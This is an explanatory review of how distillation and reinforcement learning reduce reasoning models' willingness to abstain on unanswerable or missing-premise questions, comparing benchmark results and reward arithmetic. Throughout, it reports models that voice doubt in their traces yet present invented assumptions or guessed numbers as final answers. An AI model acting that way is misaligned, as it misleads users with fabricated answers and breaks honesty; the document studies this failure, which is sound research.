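# Distillation and Reinforcement Learning as Causes of Lost Abstention in Reasoning Models

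## Two ways to train a reasoning model, and how abstention is measured

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working, called a reasoning trace, at length before giving a final answer. They do much better than ordinary chat models on competition mathematics and programming, but many are worse at recognizing when a question has no answer. The two main methods for training open reasoning models are distillation, which fine-tunes a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for reaching correct final answers to problems. It is hard to tell which method more strongly reduces a model's tendency to decline to answer, partly because most published models combine them.

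If a question asks for the value of ln(a + b) without specifying a or b, a sensible response is to explain that the value depends on them, and perhaps ask for them. Some responses supply a number anyway. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) generated fifty formula questions of this sort for *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, and printed two responses to one that asks for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ. Gemini 1.5, a chat model without special reasoning training, concluded that the value could not be determined without definitions of the symbols. The reasoning model s1.1-32B tried the number of letters in "gamma", then positions in the Greek alphabet, and after more than seventy paragraphs settled on Greek numerals, where gamma is 3 and xi is 60, for a final answer of 63.

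Fan and colleagues define the missing-premise case exactly. Let P be a set of premises, Q a question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Remove one premise and call the remainder P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise problem if

$$|F(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |F(P',Q)| \neq 1.$$

A subset of the premises can't entail anything that the full set doesn't, so F(P′, Q) can only shrink, and "other than one" means zero. For example, a question might ask how many metres a runner covers in a week by doing 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The answer is 540, but without the sprint length, the premises don't entail any total.

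Ill-posed questions are a wider class that also includes questions with no single valid answer because their premises contradict each other or one premise is false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that draws on 20 datasets, includes the false-premise question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" It defines abstention as a response that refrains from answering directly, for instance by admitting ignorance or by pointing to the part of the question that has no answer. Refusing a dangerous request is a different behaviour, so the benchmark leaves out the safety portion of one source dataset.

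### Imitation and reward

In trace distillation, developers collect questions and have a strong model, the teacher, write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They usually discard some of the results. Then they train a second model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a question q and a teacher's text y, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens:

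$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim\text{teacher}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here π_θ is the student, with weights θ. The loss counts every token equally, whether it expresses doubt midway through the trace or gives the final number. No term depends on whether that number is right or whether the question had an answer. Any such check has to happen earlier, when the developers choose which traces to keep.

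The amount of training text varies widely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their student models on about 800,000 samples in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 samples in *s1*, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Training maximises the expected reward r of the responses o that the model itself produces:

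$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,o)\big]$$

In DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes 16 responses to a question. For mathematics, a rule compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. (A separate reward covers the format of the response.) Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes the correct responses more probable and the others less probable.

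During reinforcement learning, clipping limits the effect of a single update, and a small penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its recent versions but did little to preserve its original behavior, including any readiness to abstain.

RL of this kind is on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just produced. (The term applies a little loosely, because DeepSeek's runs used each batch of 8,192 responses for sixteen successive updates, so the later updates trained on text from a slightly older version of the model.) Distillation is off-policy because the text comes from another model. On-policy training works on behaviour the model already sometimes produces, so if no response in the group abstains, there is no abstention to reward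 or punish. Off-policy training can teach the student responses that it would hardly ever have written.

Researchers disagree about how far RL is limited to what a model could already do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), a survey, cites work in which the model before RL matches its RL-trained version when given enough attempts per problem, which suggests that RL mainly narrowed the range of outputs. It also cites work that found new solutions after RL. On the first view, an RL-trained model that always guesses was already guessing some of the time before RL.

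### Where the recurring models come from

Few of the models that researchers test were trained with only one of the two methods. Hu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by RL as the dominant recipe. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort models into those trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, those trained with RL alone, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. They put DeepSeek-R1 in the first group.

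That is the right place for it, although people often cite R1 as the standard example of an RL-trained model. The pure case is its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model, that is, a model trained only to continue text. R1 itself went through four stages:

1. The developers took correct, readable traces from R1-Zero, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on thousands of them.
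2. They ran RL, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They sampled new traces from the resulting checkpoint, kept those with correct answers (about 600,000), added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other general material, and fine-tuned again.
4. They ran RL a second time, and in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps added general instructions and a reward model that stands in for human preferences.

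DeepSeek also trained the R1-Distill models on the 800,000 samples from stage 3, and did no RL on these models. The reasoning traces in those samples came from the stage 2 checkpoint, so the distilled models' teacher was that checkpoint rather than the R1 that DeepSeek later released.

| Model | Starting model | Teacher | RL on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (base) | Its own precursors: R1-Zero, then the stage 2 checkpoint | Yes, twice, each time after supervised fine-tuning |
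| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | R1's stage 2 checkpoint, for the reasoning traces | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (instruct) | R1's stage 2 checkpoint, for the reasoning traces | No |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruct) | Commonly given as DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| QwQ-32B | A 32B Qwen model; details thin | None known | Yes, probably after a supervised stage |
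| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 (base) | No distillation of long traces | Yes, as the last of three stages |

The original s1-32B learned from traces by Google's Gemini, while its follow-up, s1.1, learned from a new set of traces, so the two should not be treated as the same model. Alibaba's Qwen team announced QwQ-32B in March 2025 in a blog post with a title that highlights reinforcement learning. The post is weaker evidence of how the model was trained than DeepSeek's stage-by-stage account, so QwQ should not be assumed to be a pure RL model. Tülu 3 is an open series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the stages are supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then RL with a checkable reward. Tülu 3 writes shorter traces than R1, but its checkpoints allow abstention to be compared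 just before and just after RL, which R1's published record does not.

The starting model, listed in the second column, determines what counts as a loss. An instruct model has been further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it may have learned to ask for missing information during that training. A base model has not had this training. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B both started from instruct models, so comparing each with its starting model shows what the reasoning training changed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a natural comparison because it can hold a conversation, but the two models are products of different training on the same base model. If the distilled model abstains less, it may never have learned to abstain. Labels in the literature do not always identify the starting model correctly. Yao and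 colleagues label the 70B Llama starting model "Base", while DeepSeek's own table lists the Instruct version.

### What an abstention rate counts

The abstention rate, which Kirichenko and colleagues call abstention recall, is the share of ill-posed questions on which a model abstains. A model that declined every question would score 100%, so they also compute precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions where abstaining was right. Suppose a test has 100 ill-posed and 100 sound questions, and a model abstains on 60 of the ill-posed questions and 20 of the sound ones. Its abstention rate is 60% and its precision is 75%. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly report recall because they found that precision was generally high.

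When Fan and colleagues have both the ill-posed and the solvable version of a question, they address the same problem by testing the model on both. Gemma-2-27B, a Google chat model, abstained on 38.5% of their ill-posed competition problems but also on 11.5% of the solvable originals, so some of its abstention was indiscriminate.

Deciding whether a response abstains is difficult. Exact match, the old way to score short answers, compares strings and can fail even on ordinary facts. Yao and colleagues describe a quiz question whose stored answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so a model that answers "Brunei" scores zero. They replaced string matching with a judge, a second language model that grades the response. There is hardly any alternative for abstention, since no list could hold every way of saying that a question lacks information.

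Judges make errors too. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the judge and tested it against human labels on a sample of responses. It matched the human labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the real abstentions. But the labelled responses came from two chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answering general questions. It is less certain how well the judge classifies reasoning models' final answers on mathematics, which matter most here. The judge's instructions also include the benchmark's label for whether abstention was the right response, with a warning that the label can be wrong. This could bias the judge towards the label in doubtful cases. The bias should affect a reasoning model and its starting model similarly, so I trust differences between models more than the absolute rates.

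The two papers also define abstention differently. Fan and colleagues count a response as an abstention only if its conclusion states that the question's conditions are insufficient. On the formula questions, they count an expression that still contains variables as an answer. The *AbstentionBench* judge accepts more, including caveats and replies that cover several readings of an ambiguous question. A response that assumes a value, says so, and then computes a result could therefore count as an abstention in *AbstentionBench* but not in Fan and colleagues' paper, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

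Both teams score the end of the response and leave out the trace. Fan and colleagues pass the last two paragraphs to GPT-4o, and Kirichenko and colleagues by default pass only the final answer. This choice matters a good deal for reasoning models. The s1.1 trace about ((γ)) + Ξ repeatedly expresses doubt, and a judge that read all of it might well find an abstention, though the user receives the answer 63. When Kirichenko and colleagues added the traces, precision fell because expressions of uncertainty also appear in the traces for sound questions.

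The decoding method can also affect the results. Fan and colleagues ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, and its tests use random sampling, as *AbstentionBench* does. Greedy decoding may have caused some of the endless looping that Fan and colleagues recorded.

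### The origin of a habit and its carrier

If a distilled student abstains less often than its starting model did, there could be two explanations. RL may have taught the teacher to answer everything, and the student learned to do the same from the teacher's traces. In that case, RL caused the loss of abstention and distillation only passed it on. Alternatively, distillation may itself be the cause, because training on another model's traces reduces abstention regardless of how the teacher would have responded to an ill-posed question.

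Fan and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that overlong, fruitless reasoning begins in RL, which does too little to limit response length, and then spreads to other models through distillation. Their hypothesis is mainly about overthinking and applies to lost abstention only by extension. Testing the student before and after distillation cannot confirm it, because the teacher has usually been trained with RL, so its traces carry the effects of RL whichever explanation is correct.

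Comparing the student with its teacher helps, but the teacher available for the R1 family, the released R1, is slightly different from the model that generated the students' reasoning traces. R1 went through a further round of RL after the traces were generated, and DeepSeek based that round's helpfulness reward on a judge model's verdicts. The judge's instructions say that asking for clarification is better than answering an ambiguous request by making assumptions. This round may therefore have given R1 a small push towards abstaining that the earlier model never had.

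R1's own training also mixes distillation with RL. By DeepSeek's account, both supervised stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the second did not build on the weights from the first round of RL. Whatever the model learned about guessing in that round was passed to the final R1 through about 600,000 traces used as training text. Of the two rounds of RL, only the last trained the final R1's weights directly.

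## Missing-premise questions put to a teacher, two students and an RL-trained model

In April 2025 Fan and colleagues gave the same ill-posed questions to DeepSeek-R1, to two 32B models trained on traces from R1 or its precursor, and to QwQ-32B. They also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same family and size as three of the four. They mainly studied how long reasoning models keep writing when a question has no answer, but they also recorded every model's abstention rate. Their results therefore allow an early comparison of a teacher, two students and a model probably shaped more by RL. The comparison is rough because the developers didn't train these models to be compared.

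### The four question sets

The questions come in four sets, which differ in how easy the missing premise is to spot. For the Formula set, a program generated 50 expressions from numbers, Latin and Greek letters and operators. The expressions are nested up to three levels deep, and each has at least one letter with no value. The SVAMP set draws on a collection of elementary-school word problems, each made of a body and a question. Fan and colleagues shuffled the questions among the bodies and kept 300 mismatched pairs after checking them by hand. In one pair, Paco eats some of his cookies, and the question is how many pencils "she" has.

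The other two sets start from solvable problems, so they are the only ones with a solvable version of each question. For GSM8K, a collection of multi-step grade-school problems, the team picked problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random from each, and threw out any that people could still solve, which left 582. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, it was hard to write a filtering rule, so the team read 500 problems and removed a premise by hand from 58.

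GPT-4o judged the end of each response. On the Formula and SVAMP sets it chose between abstention and answer. On the other two it also received the answer to the original problem, and it sorted the answers into those that matched and those that didn't. One GSM8K question asks for the original price of a book that Kyle bought for \$19.50. R1's trace noted several times that the price depends on an unknown discount, then settled on 25%. The reply to the user gave \$26 and called the discount a common assumption. (GPT-4o, given the same question, asked for the discount rate.)

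Fan and colleagues' rules count that reply the same as a bare "\$26". *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a later benchmark of 274 missing-premise questions, separates the two by sorting responses into silent hallucination, explicit assumption, abstention, conditional answers and requests for the missing premise. Fan and colleagues' figures can't show how many of the lost abstentions became explicit assumptions, which would mislead a user less than silent hallucinations.

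### QwQ against the rest

The table gives abstention rates in percent. The figures in brackets are differences from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Model | Formula | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0 (−2.0) | 88.3 (−10.0) | 24.6 (−19.4) | 5.8 (−9.6) |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0 (−26.0) | 57.0 (−41.3) | 16.0 (−28.0) | 15.4 (0.0) |
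| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 (−38.0) | 84.3 (−14.0) | 16.5 (−27.5) | 3.8 (−11.6) |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 (−44.0) | 56.3 (−42.0) | 10.1 (−33.9) | 1.9 (−13.5) |

QwQ abstains least on all four sets, but this is weak evidence that RL does more damage than distillation, because most of the gaps are small. QwQ abstains on three fewer questions than R1, the next lowest, on the Formula set, one fewer than R1 on MATH, and two fewer on SVAMP than s1.1, a model with no RL of its own. Only GSM8K shows a clear gap between QwQ and the others, about 34 questions out of 582.

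The MATH column calls for particular caution because its counts are so low that a few responses could reorder it. The reported rates of 15.4, 5.8, 3.8 and 1.9% correspond to 8, 3, 2 and 1 abstentions out of 52. No whole number of abstentions out of 58 gives 1.9%, so six questions seem to be missing without explanation. The finding that s1.1 lost nothing on MATH rests on eight abstentions before training and eight after.

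Only s1.1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so only its row is a true before-and-after comparison. The other models have different origins or, in QwQ's case, an uncertain one. R1's row is the loosest comparison because its base model is much larger and comes from another company.

Chat models with no special reasoning training vary widely in how often they abstain. On the Formula set, Gemini 1.5 abstained on 20.0% of questions and Gemma-2-27B on 85.7%. Fan and colleagues did not test a chat model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1's 6.0% might represent a fall of 14 points or of 80.

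The solvable versions of the problems show that the chat model doesn't simply decline a lot. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 0.5% of the solvable GSM8K problems and 1.9% of the solvable MATH problems, so nearly all of its abstentions were justified. The reasoning models were only slightly more accurate. On the solvable GSM8K problems, QwQ was right 97.1% of the time, s1.1 95.9%, R1 94.8%, R1-Distill 94.7% and the chat model 94.0%. Ranking the models by how well they abstained on missing-premise problems exactly reverses this order, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

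OpenAI's o1 is evidence that reasoning training does not always have this effect. It reasons at length but abstained slightly more often than the chat model GPT-4o, on 78.0% of the Formula questions and 55.7% of the GSM8K set, compared with 70.0% and 46.9% for GPT-4o. A later and smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, abstained about as often as o1 on the Formula set but on only 23.7% of the GSM8K set. OpenAI has not published either model's training recipe in enough detail to explain the difference.

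### The two students against R1

R1-Distill abstains more often than R1 on every set, while s1.1 does so only on Formula and MATH. On GSM8K, s1.1 abstains about as often as R1, and on SVAMP far less often. If the students simply copied their teacher's guessing, both should abstain about as often as R1.

The SVAMP result is the hardest to explain by copying. R1 abstained on about 253 of the 300 mismatched questions and s1.1 on 171, so the student answered about 80 more questions than its presumed teacher. s1.1 probably didn't lack the ability to see the mismatch, because the model it was fine-tuned from had abstained on 98.3% of the same questions. Either the fine-tuning itself lowered the abstention rate, or the selection of traces did, by leaving out whatever leads R1 to abstain. Copying could still explain part of s1.1's loss elsewhere, since its abstention rate on GSM8K fell from 44.0%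 to 16.0%, almost exactly R1's rate. Fan and colleagues also tested copying more directly by fine-tuning a small model on fifty R1 responses, which a later section discusses.

The two students also differ widely. R1-Distill learned from about 800 times as many samples as s1.1, but s1.1 abstains less on three of the four sets, so the amount of imitated reasoning alone doesn't determine the damage. The starting models may matter more. s1.1 started from a chat model that already had a habit of abstaining, while R1-Distill must have learned whatever it knows about declining largely from DeepSeek's samples. The general material in those samples may have taught it to decline, but Fan and colleagues' experiment can't test that.

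The largest gap between a student and the teacher, 42.0% against 6.0% on the Formula set, is also among the least reliable. R1-Distill averaged 12,911 tokens per formula, against 4,757 for R1 and 285 for the chat model. An average that high suggests that some responses were cut off at a token limit, which Fan and colleagues do not state. The last two paragraphs of a cut-off response are a fragment of reasoning. If that fragment repeats "the symbols are undefined", it would count as an abstention even though the user received no final answer, and if it tries out a number, it would probably count as a guess. Cut-off responses could therefore raise or lower the rate. The same problem could affect MATH, where QwQ averaged 10,242 tokens and R1-Distill 9,876, but it matters much less for R1-Distill on SVAMP, where the average was 921.

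The paper also contains reporting errors. The main table gives R1-Distill an abstention rate of 24.6% on GSM8K, but the chart of the same results gives 33.7%. The two agree for every other model. If the chart is right, the gap to the chat model shrinks from 19.4 points to 10.3, and the student's abstention rate is even further above R1's. The table also lists identical response lengths for s1.1 and QwQ on both sets of solvable problems, while the chart shows different lengths for them on GSM8K. Someone seems to have copied a row. That error affects the solvable controls for one of the two models but not the main abstention figures. Together, the errors are a reason not to rely on small differences in the results.

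### Doubt in the trace, an answer at the end

Fan and colleagues then checked whether the models' traces raised the possibility of a missing premise. They split each trace at its blank lines and asked GPT-4o, one paragraph at a time, whether the paragraph expressed a suspicion that the answer depended on an unspecified condition. Because single judgments were unstable, they repeated each one three times. On the Formula set, every trace from all four reasoning models contained such a suspicion. The table shows the results for the GSM8K set, counting each paragraph as one step.

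| Model | Traces with a doubt (%) | Step of first doubt (average) | Steps per response (average) | Final abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3 | 3.9 | 54.9 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 16.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 100 | 1.6 | 79.9 | 16.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6 | 1.8 | 97.9 | 10.1 |

QwQ typically expressed doubt by its second paragraph, continued for more than ninety more paragraphs, and still gave an answer in nine out of ten cases. R1-Distill expressed doubt least often and abstained most often. Failure to notice the missing premise therefore can't explain why these models abstain at different rates.

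Abstaining takes two things: the model has to notice that information is missing, and that observation has to decide the final answer. If every abstention follows a doubt, the abstention rate is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{doubt})$$

The second factor, the last column divided by the first, is about 0.30 for R1-Distill (0.40 with the chart's figure), 0.17 for R1, 0.16 for s1.1 and 0.10 for QwQ. The first factor is high for all four. On these numbers, the models fail to abstain mainly because they don't act on their doubts, and this holds for the two students as well as for R1 and QwQ. Fan and colleagues similarly write that the models do not "dare" to abstain.

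That conclusion needs some discounting, because a doubt in a trace is weaker than knowledge. GPT-4o saw each paragraph without the question, so it couldn't tell whether the doubt was justified. Nor did Fan and colleagues report how often the same models express doubt on solvable problems. Reasoning models hedge a lot in any case: QwQ used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 12 times per response on solvable GSM8K problems. (On the ill-posed versions it used them about 94 times.)

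Long traces also give the judge many chances to err, but accumulated error can't account for the high rates. If the judge wrongly reported a doubt in 3% of paragraphs, a trace of 80 paragraphs would contain at least one false alarm 91% of the time, but the first would fall past step 20 on average. The recorded doubts begin between steps 1 and 4. A more plausible worry is that many of these models' traces open by raising the possibility that something is missing, whatever the question, and never conclude that it is.

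After that early doubt, the traces mostly repeat themselves. On GSM8K, s1.1 wrote roughly three times as much for an ill-posed problem as for a solvable one, and R1-Distill more than four times as much, while the chat model wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues also measured how similar the steps within s1.1's longer responses are to one another, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings of two steps point in the same direction. The average rose from 0.45 on solvable problems to 0.50 on ill-posed ones, a modest increase that is consistent with a model revisiting the same few ideas.

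### The same gap in newer models

Later experiments with better measurement show the same mismatch between noticing and abstaining. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge validated against human annotation to check whether a model recognizes in its trace that information is missing. Before any further training, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 18.6% of under-specified questions and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a newer open model, on 21.1%. Both rates are close to those Fan and colleagues found on their GSM8K set.

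Detection was lower under a stricter standard, however. RL training on missing-premise questions by Gu and colleagues improved R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's detection rate, but only to 64.7%. Fan and colleagues had reported doubt in 83.3% of traces for a larger model in the same family, with no such training. The questions and model sizes differ, but some of the discrepancy probably comes from Fan and colleagues' looser standard, which counted any doubt as suspicion. Unwillingness to abstain may therefore explain less of the failure than the 2025 figures imply, and failure to recognize the missing premise may explain more. Some unwillingness remains under the stricter standard. Even after the extra training, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained in only 52.7% of cases, and Qwen3 detected the problem in 77.8% but abstained in 63.6%. If the models abstained only when they had detected the problem, each still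 answered nearly one in five of the questions it had recognized as under-specified.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with chat models to six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each with a reasoning variant and an instruct variant. Half of the test questions resemble Fan and colleagues' GSM8K set, with one variable removed from each problem, and the other half sample the wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*. Fan and colleagues used no system prompt, so their models might have guessed because a mathematics question seemed to require a number. That explanation is much weaker here, because the prompt told every model that information might be missing and that it should then abstain.

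The reasoning variants still did worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruct variants did better at abstaining overall, though four of the six pairs drove that result. The gap between answering and abstaining differed between the two kinds of model by 1.67 in log-odds, or a factor of about five in the odds. The reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their traces. When these models went on to answer, Tsvilodub and colleagues often saw them estimate the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students for a campus, as R1 assumed a typical discount for Kyle's book.

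The paper attributes the gap to reasoning fine-tuning. Its six families include models with different training histories, but it does not separate the results by distillation and RL. The loss of abstention recurs in newer open models and under a prompt that invites abstention, but either distillation or RL could have caused it.

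## Reinforcement learning alone: four models before and after

The students in Fan and colleagues' comparison learned from a teacher that had gone through RL, so either distillation or RL could explain why they abstained less. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran RL on four open models, using mathematics problems with known answers and no traces from a stronger model. They compared how often each model declined unanswerable questions before and after, and call the resulting loss of abstention the "hallucination tax". Two of the models are base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (a small model specialised in mathematics), and two are instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

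### Building problems that have no answer

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition questions with reference answers. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write unanswerable versions in one of five ways: delete a key condition, make a key condition vague, add a condition that can't hold in reality, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one example from the prompt, a girl's parents pledge \$10 for the first kilometre of a race and double the amount for each further kilometre, but the length of the race has been deleted. Another example adds the impossible condition that a machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.

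o3-mini chose whichever change suited the problem and could decline if none did. The prompt also told it to try solving each altered problem, and to alter it again if it succeeded. The resulting dataset is Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which reuses SUM as training data, counts 36,480 problems in it, about nine for every ten in DeepScaleR.

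Two authors reviewed 300 random samples by hand, since crowd workers can't reliably judge olympiad-level problems. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes successful, but only 66.78% of GPT-4o's, which often left a problem solvable or broke it too obviously. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), so even people with the right expertise often disagreed about whether a problem had an answer. The test set contains 246 problems that a person verified, but the training problems were not checked individually. At o3-mini's error rate, roughly one in eight of them would be unsuitable.

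One of the paper's examples shows how hard the judgment can be. Someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", four answers fit: 7, 21, 37 and 40. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model whose training included SUM answered "I don't know.", claiming that infinitely many combinations would give the same average. Abstaining was right, but the reasoning was wrong because only four combinations do. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't correct this kind of mistake.

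### Abstention after 200 steps

Song and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of DeepSeek's method. Training ran for 200 steps of 1,024 responses each, or about five passes through the 40,007 problems left after they held some out for testing. Every question ended with an instruction to put "I don't know." in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. In the plain runs, every training problem had a reference answer, and the model earned 1 for matching it and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

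They tested each model on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems from UMWP that people had labelled unanswerable; 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all the aliens are; and the 246 verified SUM problems. The paper gives only one before-and-after pair as numbers: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before RL and 8% afterwards. A chart of the other pairs shows that abstention fell for every model on every set. Nine of the twelve final rates are 2% or lower. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP (8%) and SelfAware (9%), and the 1.5B model on SelfAware (16%).

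The loss of more than 80% given in the abstract must be a relative fall, because the models' average abstention rates across the three sets started between 0 and 20%, so no single rate could have been above about 60%. The one pair with published numbers had a relative fall of 73%.

### Why guessing wins

Let p be the probability that a model's answer to a problem is right if it gives one, and let r_c, r_w and r_a be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Answering earns p·r_c + (1 − p)·r_w on average, which is more than abstaining earns when

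$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

Under a correctness reward, r_c is 1 and the other two rewards are 0, so the threshold is 0. The expected reward is p for a guess and 0 for an abstention, so guessing yields more reward on average even on a problem the model gets right one time in a hundred.

Training adjusts probabilities gradually and may never reach the best policy, but the adjustments point the same way. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the choice as a single switch: the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a learned number. With no penalty for errors, their gradient reduces to

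$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial v} = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,p,$$

which is positive whenever p is. Every problem that the model can sometimes solve pushes it towards answering. The push is weak if the model already answers nearly every time.

The same thing happens in DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose that a model writes eight responses to a problem, of which one is correct, six are wrong and one abstains. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.331. The advantages are

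$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38.$$

The update penalises the abstention exactly as much as it penalises a wrong answer. The seven responses that gave an answer have an average advantage of about +0.05, because one of them was right. So if the model learns anything about whether to answer in general, beyond the particular numbers it wrote, this update favours answering.

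PPO predicts the reward with a second network, the critic, instead of comparing answers within a group. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.125, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.875, while a wrong answer and an abstention both have −0.125. The scale differs from GRPO's, but in both methods an abstention has no higher an advantage than a wrong answer.

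GRPO provides no learning signal from a group with no correct response, because all eight rewards are 0, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes this as a basic failure of the method under right-or-wrong rewards, and it also occurs when all the responses are correct. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL for factual questions, gives the smallest example, a group of one abstention and one fabricated answer. The two rewards are equal, so the update doesn't reinforce the abstention over the fabrication.

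As a result, training never rewards the most justified abstentions, those on problems that the model can't solve, but it penalizes abstentions on problems that the model occasionally solves. If each response has a 10% chance of being right, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one correct response, compared with only 8% of groups if the chance is 1%.

### From solvable problems to unanswerable ones

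The reward argument covers only problems that have a reference answer. An ill-posed question has none, so p is undefined. The plain runs included no deliberately unanswerable problems, so the reward never acted on the kind of question in the three test sets. Abstention on those questions must have fallen because the model generalised from solvable problems, where answering always had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

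Che and colleagues' analysis suggests how a habit can spread this way. In their model, training on one group of questions affects another because the questions share parameters. If each question had its own parameter for answering or abstaining, training on one would not affect the others. A real language model shares nearly all its weights across questions. Che and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which penalties for wrong answers on hard questions teach a model to decline questions it can solve, but shared parameters can also spread a tendency to answer.

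The habit also spread beyond mathematics. After training only on competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on just 1% of the unanswerable factual questions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also reports that RL on mathematics without tools made models more likely to hallucinate in later tests with tools.

Every question ended with the same invitation to say "I don't know.", and in the plain runs the models never earned a reward for accepting it. They may have learned to ignore that particular sentence, in addition to or instead of losing a broader tendency to abstain. Song and colleagues didn't test the models with a different invitation, or with none, which would help to separate the two explanations.

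### Replacing a tenth of the problems

If the reward causes the loss of abstention, rewarding justified abstention should prevent it. Song and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM versions, on which only "I don't know." earned a reward of 1. The table gives abstention rates in percent after plain RL and after RL with the 10% mix.

| Model | UMWP, plain | UMWP, 10% mix | SelfAware, plain | SelfAware, 10% mix | SUM test, plain | SUM test, 10% mix |
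|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 2 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

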